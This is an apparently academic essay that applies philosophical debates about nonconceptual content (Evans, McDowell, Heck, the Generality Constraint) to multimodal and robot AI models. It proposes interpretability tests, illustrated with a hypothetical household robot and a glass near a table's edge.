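# Nonconceptual representation of value in multimodal and embodied AI models

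## What is nonconceptual content, and where in an AI model could it be?

A mental state has nonconceptual content if someone can be in that state without having the concepts used to describe what it represents. In the standard example, most people who see two paint chips in very similar shades of red will notice that they differ, but will call both "red". An ordinary viewer lacks the concepts red27 and red29, which a specialist with a numbered chart might have, but the viewer's experience still presents one exact shade on the left and a slightly different one on the right. If this description is correct, people can represent more of the world than their concepts cover.

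Since the early 1980s, philosophers have debated whether adults, infants and animals have mental states with nonconceptual content. The same question applies to artificial neural networks that take in images, and it has practical importance when the content concerns danger, harm, beauty or success. These networks are vision models, which process images alone; vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text; and vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. The internal states of some of these models might carry information about how good or bad something is, in a form that is not conceptual and that the model cannot put into words. Much of AI supervision consists of reading what models write, which would miss such information.

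### Concepts and the thoughts they build

In this debate, a concept is a reusable part of thought that combines with other parts and plays a role in inference. Suppose a woman believes that her car is in the driveway. An arrangement of particles ultimately makes her belief true, but a list of those particles would describe her belief badly, because she doesn't think of her car that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) states the general rule, called the conceptual constraint, that a description of what someone thinks or says should use only concepts that person has.

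The rule rests on a pair of assumptions. One is that a description of somebody's state of mind has to be faithful to how that person takes the world to be. The other is that a person's concepts settle how he or she takes the world to be. Nonconceptualists accept the demand for faithfulness and reject the assumption about concepts. They think the viewer of the paint chips takes the world to contain two exact shades, and that a faithful description has to mention both, whatever concepts the viewer lacks. (Some theorists drop the demand for faithfulness altogether and treat every content as a set of possible worlds. All content then comes out nonconceptual, and there is little left to argue about.)

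The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test for whether a thought has concepts as its parts, called the Generality Constraint. Whoever can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". For example, a child who can think that the stove is hot and that the dog is friendly can also think that the dog is hot and that the stove is friendly. Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, points out that Evans's followers take this to be a necessary truth about thinking. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the weaker claim that a creature that broke this rule would be very unlikely.

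Heck's *Are There Different Kinds of Content?* distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the constraint. The weak reading requires only that all four thoughts be available. The strong reading adds a reason they are available, which is that the child has one ability to think of the stove and a separate ability to think of things as hot, and so doesn't have to learn each new combination separately. A creature could in principle satisfy the weak reading with four unrelated abilities, one for each thought. Heck finds such a creature implausible, since it would be a mystery why learning to think one thing about stoves should make the other thoughts available too. This is less of a mystery for a neural network, because one that has met most of the combinations in its training data could pass the weak test without having anything that should be called a concept.

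How much content counts as nonconceptual also depends on what having a concept requires. On the least demanding account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who can tell Fs from non-Fs has the concept F. Any image classifier that sorts dogs from cats would then have the concept dog, which would immediately settle whether AI models can have concepts. The most demanding account also requires being able to justify the judgement that something is an F, which rules out infants and possibly some adults. The Generality Constraint falls somewhere between these accounts and has the advantage that experimenters can test for it.

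### What Evans proposed and McDowell denied

Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* was published in 1982, two years after his death. Its editor, John McDowell, later became the leading opponent of its claims about perception. Evans described an "informational system" with three components: perception, memory and communication with other people. He wrote in a footnote that "the senses yield non-conceptual information, whereas language embodies conceptual information". Kelly's *What Makes Perceptual Content Non-conceptual?* identifies this footnote as the first appearance of the phrase "non-conceptual information". On this picture, a perceiver starts with nonconceptual information and forms a thought by applying concepts to it.

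Kelly finds several separate ideas behind the claim. Evans believed that people share perception and memory with animals, which he took to have no beliefs in the full sense. He also thought that what we perceive does not depend on what we believe. Kelly illustrates this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. And Evans doubted that anyone has "as many colour concepts as there are shades of colour" that the eye can tell apart, as in the earlier paint-chip case.

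Evans's idea about action is the one most directly relevant to robots. When people hear a sound from the left, they do not work out which way to turn their heads. If they did, Evans reasoned, two people could hear a sound as coming from the same place but be disposed to turn in opposite directions because they had calculated differently, which seems to make no sense. He concluded that having this kind of spatial information consists at least partly in being disposed to do various things. Kelly considers this Evans's most promising suggestion but is unimpressed by his appeal to animals, which persuades only people who already share Evans's intuition about them.

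McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) denies that experience contains any such layer of information beneath concepts. In passages collected in Ablondi's *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content*, McDowell holds that conceptual capacities are "already operative in experience itself". He replies to the paint chip example that a viewer who lacks the concept red27 can still think "that shade" while looking at the chip, and that this pointing concept is exactly as fine-grained as the experience. His deeper reason concerns justification. Seeing that a cup is yellow gives a person a reason to believe that it is. McDowell thinks a bare impact on the senses could cause the belief, and could excuse the person for holding it, but that nothing outside the reach of concepts could be a reason for it. He complains that the alternative "offers us at best exculpations where we wanted justifications".

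Heck draws a consequence from this that matters for anyone who tries to learn about a system's states by asking it. Suppose perception supports belief only by passing on its content, so that what one believes is just what one saw. Then any part of an experience that one cannot conceptualise cannot enter into thought, and no verbal report could reflect it. McDowell accepts that result. Heck considers it a serious problem, and argues that a belief can stand in rational relations to a state whose content is not conceptual at all. If Heck is right, being nonconceptual does not by itself prevent content from being reported, and one has to find out in each case how much of it can be. A fully conceptual belief may also go unreported, because nobody asks or because the speaker would rather not say.

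### Two things the claim could mean

The claim that perception is nonconceptual is ambiguous, and much of the literature since 2000 is about this ambiguity. According to the state view, someone can be in a perceptual state without having the concepts that describe its content. For example, a viewer can see the shade red27 without having the concept red27. This view is compatible with perceptions and beliefs having the same kind of content. The content view is stronger, holding that they have different kinds of content, and in particular that a perception's content, unlike a belief's, is not built out of concepts.

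Heck argues that the paint chips support only the state view, because they show that the viewer lacks a concept but not what the experience's content is made of. To support the content view, Heck turns to the mental maps that people use to find their way around. A belief has a negation, and any two beliefs have a disjunction ("the museum is north of the river or the bus has gone"), but no map is the negation of another. One can correct a list of beliefs by striking out a single item, but moving the museum's marker on a map also changes its relations to many of the other places there. People can also know how to get somewhere but be unable to give directions unless they imagine walking the route. Heck concludes that the content of such a map has a different structure from the content of a belief, and that visual experience resembles the map.

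Some philosophers think the two views can't be kept distinct. José Luis Bermúdez asks why beliefs would require concepts and perceptions would not, if they do differ in this way. The obvious explanation is that they have different kinds of content, but the state view alone can't appeal to that difference. Its defender can reply that belief and perception play different roles in the mind, but this raises the same question of why one role requires concepts and the other doesn't.

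Toribio reaches the same conclusion from the requirement that a description of a creature's state fit how the creature takes the world to be. How it takes the world to be depends on its cognitive capacities, so if it has no conceptual capacities, it would be a mistake to credit its states with conceptual content. This moves the argument from the state view to the content view. Whether the state view collapses into the content view in this way remains disputed. Those who deny it can point out that people seem literally to believe what they see, which is hard to reconcile with perception and belief having different kinds of content.

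Heck and Toribio agree that the kind of content a state has depends on the structure of the representation that carries it, and this is the most useful part of the exchange for work on AI models. It makes the content view at least partly an empirical question. It is hard to settle for brains, where nobody can record everything, but researchers with access to an artificial network's weights can record every number the network computes.

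### Where philosophers have found it, and where a network fits

Nonconceptualists have looked for nonconceptual content in three places: conscious perceptual experience, subpersonal processing, and the minds of animals and human infants. Conscious perceptual experience, which includes the paint chip example, has been discussed most. Subpersonal processing is computation that goes on in a person but is not something the person thinks or notices. In David Marr's theory of early vision, for instance, the visual system finds edges by registering "zero-crossings", mathematical markers of abrupt changes in brightness. People can see edges without having the concept of a zero-crossing, and their beliefs do not affect whether the visual system registers one. In a well-known experiment by Renée Baillargeon, infants who had grown used to watching a screen rotate through 180 degrees paid renewed attention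 when it appeared to pass through a solid box behind it. They evidently expected the box to stop the screen, but it is disputed whether this expectation involved a concept of an object. If the expectation belongs to a specialised system for tracking objects, and the infant cannot use it in thinking about anything else, it fails the Generality Constraint.

The image-processing part of a neural network looks most like early vision. It computes its results from pixels in stages, and the terms used to describe each stage are the engineer's, not the network's. Adrian Cussins made a similar connection in 1990, when he suggested that networks of simple connected units were the natural machinery to underlie nonconceptual experience. A robot model that outputs only movements is more like the animal case, since its behaviour is the main evidence we have. A VLM is a mixed case, because its visual stage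 feeds a language model that recombines words freely enough to be at least a candidate for having concepts. This arrangement is close to the one Evans described, in which an informational system supplies a system for applying concepts.

A vision model with no language component may have no concepts at all, which raises the question of whether something without concepts can have nonconceptual content. In 1992, the philosopher Christopher Peacocke argued that it cannot. He thought that to represent places as parts of an objective world, a creature must keep track of its own position among them, and that this requires a rudimentary concept of itself. Bermúdez replied that a creature can track its position without such a concept, and by 2002 Peacocke agreed. If they are right, a lack of concepts does not by itself prevent a model trained only on images from having nonconceptual content.

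A network need not be conscious to have nonconceptual content. Evans seems to have thought that perceptual information is non-conscious until the perceiver applies concepts to it, and nobody supposes that registering a zero-crossing feels like anything. Under Crane's definition in *The nonconceptual content of experience*, which doesn't mention consciousness, a state has nonconceptual content if being in it does not entail possessing the concepts that properly characterise that content. The definition is broad enough to cover a tree with 70 rings, which carries the information that it is 70 years old without needing the concept of a year.

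The tree also shows how easily something can carry information. If a network's internal states carry information about danger only in the way that rings carry information about age, that is only mildly interesting. It is more interesting if the network uses the information, and more so still if the state can in some sense be mistaken. Some philosophers would still object to the word "content". McDowell regards all talk of content below the level of the person as "as if" talk, useful to scientists but not literally true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this conflicts with how cognitive scientists work. The neutral term "value-relevant state" is enough for describing experiments. It means an internal state that carries information about how good, bad, safe or harmful something is, whether or not the model represents it as such. Whether anything can represent a thing as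 bad without a concept such as dangerous or cruel is a separate and harder problem.

### How an image passes through a model

A typical VLM has three parts. The first is an encoder, a network that cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Its layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of fur comes to reflect the dog it belongs to. Developers usually use an encoder that has already been trained, often to match images with their captions.

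The projector, usually a small network, then converts the encoder's vectors into vectors of the size that the language model uses for words. This step does not require a patch's vector to match the vector for any particular word. The language model receives the converted patches and the words of the user's question as one sequence, processes it through its layers, and gives a score to every item in its vocabulary. The system picks an item, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The language model can therefore receive information in a form that corresponds to no single word, but it produces its answer in words.

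A VLA keeps most of this design but outputs robot actions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares five VLAs. RT-2, which introduced the approach, was a VLM trained further to output robot actions as if they were words. Later designs produce movements as continuous numbers. Several of these, including π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, add an "action expert", a second network that draws on the VLM's internal states and generates a short stretch of movement at a time. In π0.5, the expert uses those states at every layer. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, alternates layers that use the VLM's states with layers in which the planned movements interact only with one another. In models with an action expert, information can pass from the camera to the gripper without being turned into words.

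The training also differs. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that developers train recent VLAs on images, language, the positions of the robot's body and recorded movements together. In their view, some of the internal states survive training because they help the robot pick movements that bring about the intended result, a role that tree rings don't have.

### Reading activations and changing them

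An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Activations are where one would look for a representation. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for the thing in the world that it responds to, which can cause confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay written for these researchers by a philosopher, recommends the older terms "vehicle" and "content". The vehicle is the part of the network that does the representing, such as a direction in the space of activations, and the content is what it represents, such as fur. Finding out which vehicle carries a content is a separate task from finding out what the content is and whether it is conceptual.

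The simplest tool is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations for many inputs, labels each input (dangerous or safe, say) and fits a linear model that predicts the label from the activation. The probe finds a direction w such that w · h, the extent of the activation h along that direction, separates the two groups. Because the researcher supplies the labels, a successful probe for danger shows that the activations contain information that corresponds to the researcher's concept of danger, but not that the model has that concept.

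A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set. Grant and colleagues used four or eight times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, and allowed 64 to be active at a time. After training, researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name.

An SAE's reconstruction can be accurate overall and still lose information the model needs. Grant and colleagues averaged the activations of the robot model π0.5 over a stretch of movement before passing them through the SAE. The reconstruction still accounted for more than 95% of the variance, but when they put it back into the model, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

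Two further tools change the activations while the model runs. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, and observes how the output changes with the strength α. In activation injection, the researcher records the activations from one run and writes them over the activations in another, at chosen layers, before the rest of the computation continues. With a robot, this can mean replaying the internal states from one task, moment by moment, while the camera is pointed at a different scene. Both methods need a control, because almost any large disturbance will change what a model does. A common control is to repeat the procedure with a random direction of the same size.

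These tools test for different things. A property is decodable if a probe can read it off the activations, and it is used if changing it there changes what the model does. Decodability alone doesn't show that the information affects the model's behaviour. Use is harder to rule out, because a network may store the same information several times over, so changing one copy may have no effect. When Grant and colleagues switched off single SAE features, they saw no effect in between 28% and 92% of the concept and task combinations they tried, depending on the model, which they attributed to redundancy.

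The paper's own experiments show that a probe can find information in a model without showing how much the model depends on it. In all five VLAs, a linear probe on the late layers could identify the kind of instruction the model had received (correct, empty, negated and so on) with more than 99% accuracy. Without the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 98% to 12% on tasks where the scene is compatible with several goals, but only from 100% to 96% on tasks where the scene makes the goal obvious. On the tasks with the obvious goal, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 89.2% to zero in 500 attempts, although the probes had been more than 99% accurate on both models.

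## How can a conceptual state of a model be told from a nonconceptual one?

A state must have content to be either conceptual or nonconceptual, and philosophers disagree about whether the states of neural networks have any. A linear probe may be able to detect danger from a model's activations even if those activations only correlate with danger, as a tree's rings correlate with its age, and do not represent it.

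### What makes a state about something

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything beyond what people read into them. The program can relate its symbols only to other symbols, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neural networks face a similar "vector grounding problem". A language model's vectors for "coconut" and "tree" are numerically related to each other, but those relations don't obviously connect either vector to actual coconuts or trees.

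Their solution borrows from philosophers' theories about brains and has two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. Some neurons in the visual cortex meet both conditions, because they respond to edges and evolution preserved them because animals that detect edges do better. The second condition also explains how a state can misrepresent something. When people look at the Kanizsa triangle, they see an outline that isn't drawn, and these neurons respond where there is no edge. That counts as an error because the neurons' function is to signal edges. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age but weren't selected for doing so, so they can't misrepresent it.

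Chatbots meet the second condition most clearly when developers train them on human judgements about which of two answers is more accurate. States survive this training because they help produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activations that indicated whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they edited the activations to flip a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

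On this account, content depends on history. If an untrained network had, by chance, exactly the same weights as a trained one, it would give the same answers, but its states would represent nothing. So measuring activations is not enough to determine whether a state has content. One also needs to know how the developers trained the model.

On this account, a model needs neither images nor a body for its states to have content, and neither is sufficient. CLIP, a pair of encoders, learned to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking anything in the world, since the training rewarded only the matching. If they are right, a state in a CLIP encoder could correlate perfectly with danger and still not represent it. But this doubt may be too strong. Captions mostly describe what is in the picture, so an encoder that tracks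 dogs will match captions about dogs better than one that doesn't. This is close to their own reasoning about Othello-GPT, although captions don't follow fixed rules as Othello does.

Giving a language model a robot body does not ensure that the model learns from acting. In SayCan, an early robot system, a language model broke a spoken request into steps and a robot carried them out, but nobody used the robot's successes and failures to train the model. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast such systems with Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training ties perception to action and success. They also raise the possibility that the contents of these newer models are partly alien, because a model could track what matters for control "without carving things the way we do".

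### Objections to content in networks

Wolfgang Stegemann, a reader of that post, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that adding causal complexity changes nothing. The objection fails because Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that networks understand anything, just as neurons can represent edges without understanding them. Another sceptical reader, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also tune the simple controllers in heating systems so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. A defender of the account can accept that such a controller has minimal content. Many simple systems would then have content, but the tree still would not.

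Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, deny that networks encode representations of external things. Engineers often call a layer's activations a "representation" of an image because they can reuse them for another task. They argue that this makes the activations representations only for the engineer. They add that the activations correspond to one particular image, not to a general property, and that nobody can perfectly recover the image from them. But they mainly argue against the idea that networks learn symbols that each stand for something, like the symbols a programmer assigns in a computer. A nonconceptualist can agree that networks have no such symbols, because nonconceptual examples such as a mental map or the look of a shade of red aren't symbols of this kind either. The objection therefore weakens the claim that networks have concepts more than the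 claim that they have nonconceptual content.

Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) offers a more general reply to pessimists. Early AI researchers tried to build content into their programs, with disappointing results, and many of their successors lost interest in it. But people are neural networks too, and some of their brain states have content even though nobody designed them around a theory of it. So a theory of content that couldn't apply to a neural network would fail for people.

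Other theories hold that a state represents something because their structures match, as a map's layout matches a town's. A rat's brain contains "place cells", each most active in a particular location, and the connections between these cells match which places are next to each other. Researchers have found similar correspondences in language models. Abdou and colleagues, for example, compared the activations that colour words produced in three text-only models with a standard model of how similar colours look, and found a modest match.

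Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match gives a state content only if the system's processing is sensitive to the internal structure and its success depends on how good the match is. The colour result doesn't yet meet this standard, because the models may be exploiting a match with how people use colour words, which in turn happens to match the colours. A state that tracks danger in a caption-trained encoder is open to the same doubt, since it may track what people tend to write under alarming photographs.

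Success also depends on what the task is. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name capitals but succeeds if its task is to predict what people would write. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he looks to training to determine which task the model has. These theories differ, but they support roughly the same working standard, which is that a state has content if it carries information, the model uses it, and training preserved it for that reason.

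### An example: the glass on the table

A hypothetical household robot has a model that can answer questions and move an arm. A probe on the model's activations can read how far a glass is from the edge of a table, to within half a centimetre. When researchers alter this state, the arm approaches the glass more slowly or pushes it back from the edge. The developers trained the model on recordings of people who kept glasses from falling. If a strip of dark tape across the table puts the model into the state that normally goes with a glass about to fall, the state is mistaken. The state therefore meets the working standard. When asked where the glass is, the model outputs "near the edge" or "in the middle of the table".

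This state is value-relevant because a glass close to the edge is likely to break. Philosophers' arguments about perception suggest five tests for whether the state is conceptual, which is a separate question from whether it represents the glass's position as bad.

### Does the model discriminate more finely than it describes?

The paint-chip argument suggests comparing the differences the model can detect with those it can describe. Researchers could show it pairs of pictures in which the glass has moved by half a centimetre, and check whether the arm responds differently while the description stays the same. If so, the model is using information that its description leaves out.

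This result could have several less interesting explanations. Any change to a picture changes some of the encoder's numbers, so researchers should check that the state still tracks the distance when the lighting and camera angle vary. The model may also have chosen a coarse description when it could have given a finer one. Unlike the ordinary viewer of the paint chips, it has words for every distance, such as "2.3 centimetres", so researchers should also ask for a number and compare the precision of the answers with that of the arm. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke observed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that people see an object as being a quite definite distance away, but not as being a particular number of inches or centimetres away. A model could likewise be accurate to half a centimetre with its arm but very inaccurate when stating the distance in inches or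 centimetres.

McDowell would reply that the model might still have a pointing concept, "that distance". Much of the debate about this reply concerns what having such a concept requires.

### Does the model recognise the same thing later?

McDowell accepts that a concept must remain available for thought after the experience ends, so a viewer who has the concept "that shade" must still be able to use it once the paint chip is out of view. Kelly calls this the re-identification condition. It creates a problem for McDowell because people can distinguish far more shades than they can recognise again, even after a short interval. By this standard, they see shades for which they have no concept.

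The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two defences of the reply. Bill Brewer tries to revise the condition, and Philippe Chuard tries to show that no version of it is necessary. Joseph Levine raises another objection, which doesn't rely on memory. He argues that one has to see a colour before one can point to it in thought, so the pointing can't be what gives the experience its content. Brewer answers that having the experience just is entertaining a content that includes the pointing concept, so the seeing and the concept are not two events in sequence.

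Researchers could show the robot the glass at one distance, take it away, and later ask which of several glasses is at the same distance. But a correct answer would be weaker evidence of a concept than it would be for a person. A language model can usually access its stored activations for everything earlier in the conversation, including the original picture. It can therefore compare the two pictures almost as if they were side by side, which requires no concept of the distance. A fairer test would ask the question in a new conversation, where the model could rely only on what it has learned in its weights.

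If the model passes this fairer version, it satisfies McDowell's condition, and the argument from fineness of grain no longer shows that the state is nonconceptual. The state may still be nonconceptual, though, because having a concept for everything one sees is different from needing those concepts to see it, as critics of McDowell have noted. If the model fails, that is evidence for a nonconceptual state only if one accepts the re-identification condition and the researchers have ruled out that the model misunderstood the question.

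### Can the model recombine the state freely?

Nonconceptualists also argue that perception and belief differ in format, with perception being analog and belief digital. The philosopher Fred Dretske called a representation digital if it carries the information that something has a certain property and nothing more specific about that thing. An analog representation always carries extra information. The sentence "the glass is near the edge" doesn't specify how near, but a photograph can't show a glass near an edge without showing roughly how near it is.

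Jacob Beck connects this to the Generality Constraint. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he argues that analog states of magnitude are nonconceptual because they fail to recombine as concepts should. Animals and people share a rough sense of quantity whose precision depends on the ratio between the amounts. An animal that had only this sense might represent 10 things as fewer than 20, and 11 as fewer than 22, but be unable to represent 10 as fewer than 11. If it had separate concepts of each number and of being fewer, the last comparison should be available too. (One could object that the animal has the concepts and merely can't apply them precisely enough.)

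For the glass, the simplest version of the test is to change the object. Researchers could take the state from a picture of a glass near the edge and inject it at the position of a mug that is safe. If the arm then rescues the mug, the state seems to have separable parts, one for the object and one for its position. But the training data might have contained many mugs near edges, so a better choice would be something the model has probably never seen near an edge, such as a tortoise. Experiments that inject a robot model's states from one task into another are a version of the same test.

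Even with the tortoise, a positive result wouldn't establish that the state is conceptual. Heck's example of nonconceptual content was a mental map, even though one can put any marker anywhere on a map. Heck found that maps lack negation and disjunction, so the decisive test is whether the state can represent that the glass is not near the edge without representing some other distance, or that either the glass or the mug is near the edge without settling which. A state that always takes a particular value for each object can do neither, however freely it combines objects with positions.

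Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, distinguishes two styles of computation. In the content-specific style, the network learns what to do with each range of inputs separately, so what it learns about one range helps little with another. In the other style, it applies the same operation whatever the contents are. For example, a system that stores past episodes can estimate the value of any new situation by finding similar episodes and averaging their rewards. Shea argues that human concepts take part in both kinds of computation and mediate between them. A glass state that could only slow the arm would take part only in content-specific computation. If it were a concept, the model should also be able to use it in comparisons and inferences that it hadn't learned one by one.

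Language models show some signs of general operations like these. In a study that Williams discusses, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a vector to its activations. Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". But it often raised the right city's rank without changing the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Recombination can evidently be partial, and Evans's all-or-nothing condition doesn't cover such cases.

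### Does the state ignore what the model is told?

Athanassios Raftopoulos and Vincent Müller hold that content is nonconceptual if and only if it comes from a process that a person's beliefs and concepts cannot influence. For example, the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who have measured them and know they are equal.

To test for insulation, researchers could falsely tell the model that the glass is in the middle of the table, then show it the picture. They would also need to check that the model had taken in the false statement, for instance by seeing whether its answers changed. If the answers changed but the state still followed the glass's real position, the state would resemble the persisting illusion.

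A network can pass this test merely because of its architecture. In the standard VLM, the encoder receives only the image, so no instruction can reach it. In most designs, each position in the language model's sequence can draw only on earlier positions, so if the image comes before the user's words, those words can't affect how the model processes the image patches. The test is informative only if the instruction comes first and the state is in a part of the model that the instruction can reach.

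The theory behind the test also has problems in both directions. In one direction, concepts can influence a state without making it conceptual. People who know that bananas are yellow tend to see them as slightly yellow even when they are grey. In an experiment by Hansen and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people asked to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked grey made it slightly blue. Their knowledge influenced what they saw, but someone who had never heard of bananas could have an experience of the same colour. Similarly, if telling the robot that the glass is safe shifted its state by a centimetre, the state could still be nonconceptual.

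Insulation from beliefs may not be enough to make a state nonconceptual either. *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* (Müller, 2005) builds on Jerry Fodor's theory that perception is carried out by modules, which are fast, specialised systems with no access to a person's beliefs. Fodor suggested that the visual module's output includes everyday categories such as "dog". Müller finds it unclear how an insulated system could have acquired such a concept. A trained image encoder gives one possible answer, since it can learn to sort dogs from cats during training and then do so without instruction when in use. Whether it then has the concept of a dog depends on how demanding one's account of concepts is, and insulation doesn't help to decide that.

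### Can the model report the state?

People presumably acquire the concept of red partly by seeing red things. If they couldn't see red without already having the concept, this explanation would be circular. According to the philosopher Adina Roskies, conceptualists who reject that explanation have to accept an implausible amount of innate knowledge.

Researchers can check the order in which a network's states and abilities appear, because developers save copies of a model during training. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, did this with DeepMind's chess program, which learned by playing itself and never saw a human game. They could read many human chess concepts off its activations, and many of these became readable at about the time its knowledge of openings was developing fastest. If the glass state appeared in early copies of the robot's model,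 before the model could use "near the edge" correctly, then the state wouldn't depend on the ability to use those words. But the model might already have had the concept without having connected it to the words. Probes can also sometimes read properties off an untrained network, so the researchers would need to compare the early copies with an untrained one.

Asking the model about the glass is the most direct of the five tests, but the least informative about concepts. A correct answer doesn't show that it comes from the state, because the model might have worked it out separately from the picture. To check, researchers could alter the state and see whether the answer changes with it. If it does, the state is reportable, but if Heck is right, that doesn't make it conceptual. Nor does a failure to report make it nonconceptual. (In language models, one place to look for reportable states is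 the J-space, the small part of the activations whose directions each dispose the model to say a certain word.)

Researchers could give the model a new word instead of relying on the words it already has. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a word to a language model by training only the vector for that word, using examples of what it should mean. They then asked the model what the word meant. The model described a word trained on incorrect answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, the researchers replaced the word in the prompt with its description and tested whether this had the same effect.

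This method could give the robot something like McDowell's "that distance". Suppose researchers trained a new word, "blick", on pictures of glasses two centimetres from the edge, and the model could then follow the instruction "move the mug until it is blick". That would suggest the model already had what it needed to use the concept and lacked only the word. But the training finds any vector that produces the right behaviour, and that vector may be unrelated to the state the probe found.

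### Concepts that people lack

New words can also reveal meanings that seem to exist only for a model. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a case in which researchers trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym, which makes no sense to an English speaker, but when the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to questions, the responses became substantially shorter.

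Whether a state is nonconceptual depends on how it relates to the concepts of the system that has it, not on whether people can describe it. A model could recombine and reason with a concept that no human shares. It could also have a nonconceptual state that people can easily describe, as an engineer might describe the glass state in centimetres.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines already have concepts humans lack, and that people will need new words for them. They value words partly because people can reuse and combine them, as with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is close to what the Generality Constraint requires. But they also count skills and ways of grouping things as concepts, which is a much less demanding standard.

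Their main example of a concept that is alien but learnable comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The researchers looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero that strong human players don't have. From a given position, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and ranks some above others. For each candidate concept, the researchers looked for a sparse vector v (one with few large entries) that satisfied v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ is the activation in the higher-ranked continuation and z⁻ the activation in a lower-ranked one. Such a vector represents something more present in the higher-ranked continuation. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

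The researchers kept a vector only if they could teach its concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero through example positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because directions drawn from human games could reconstruct them about as well as directions drawn from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or gave them verbal explanations. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, though one went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Of the 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one pair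 of puzzles, AlphaZero prepared unusual long-term sacrifices with quiet moves, and one grandmaster called the idea useful but "not natural".

This suggests, but only weakly, that the grandmasters learned new concepts. The sample was tiny, the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and no comparison group studied AlphaZero's play without the selected concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have partly prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general.

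If the grandmasters did learn something, they acquired a concept that humans had lacked, since they could apply the idea to positions they had not seen. This doesn't show that AlphaZero's own state was conceptual, because people often acquire concepts from things that have none. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps another player or program solve a task, and they didn't test whether AlphaZero could recombine it in the way Evans requires. AlphaZero's states also apply only to chess. Some philosophers deny that infants have a concept of an object because they hold that a concept must be usable outside one specialised domain, and by that standard AlphaZero's states aren't concepts either. The study does show that inability to describe a state is a poor guide to whether it is conceptual, since the researchers could describe these ideas only roughly, but grandmasters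 could apparently learn to use them.

### Which tests bear only on the state view

Four of the five tests (discrimination, recognition, insulation and report) concern the relation between a state and the concepts the model has or uses. They can support the state view, but they don't show whether the state's content differs in kind from a belief's. Only the fifth test, recombination, concerns how the content is put together and so bears directly on the content view. If Bermúdez and Toribio are right that the state view leads to the content view, the other four tests can also support the content view indirectly.

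Researchers can test the state view more directly on a network than on a person, because they can run the image encoder without the language model. If the glass state is still there, it doesn't depend on any concept that belongs to the language model. A critic could answer that the encoder has concepts of its own, but by anything like Evans's standard, the critic would have to show that the encoder can recombine them.

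If the robot's state survived in the encoder, tracked the glass's position to within half a centimetre and was unaffected by false instructions, the state view would have good support. If the state also had to represent a particular distance for every glass, and could never represent merely that a glass was not near the edge, there would also be a case for the content view. But if the same state, in the language model, could take part in negations, disjunctions and inferences about objects the robot had never handled, it would be reasonable to call it a concept, even if nobody had a word for it.

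## Can something be represented as good or bad without evaluative concepts?

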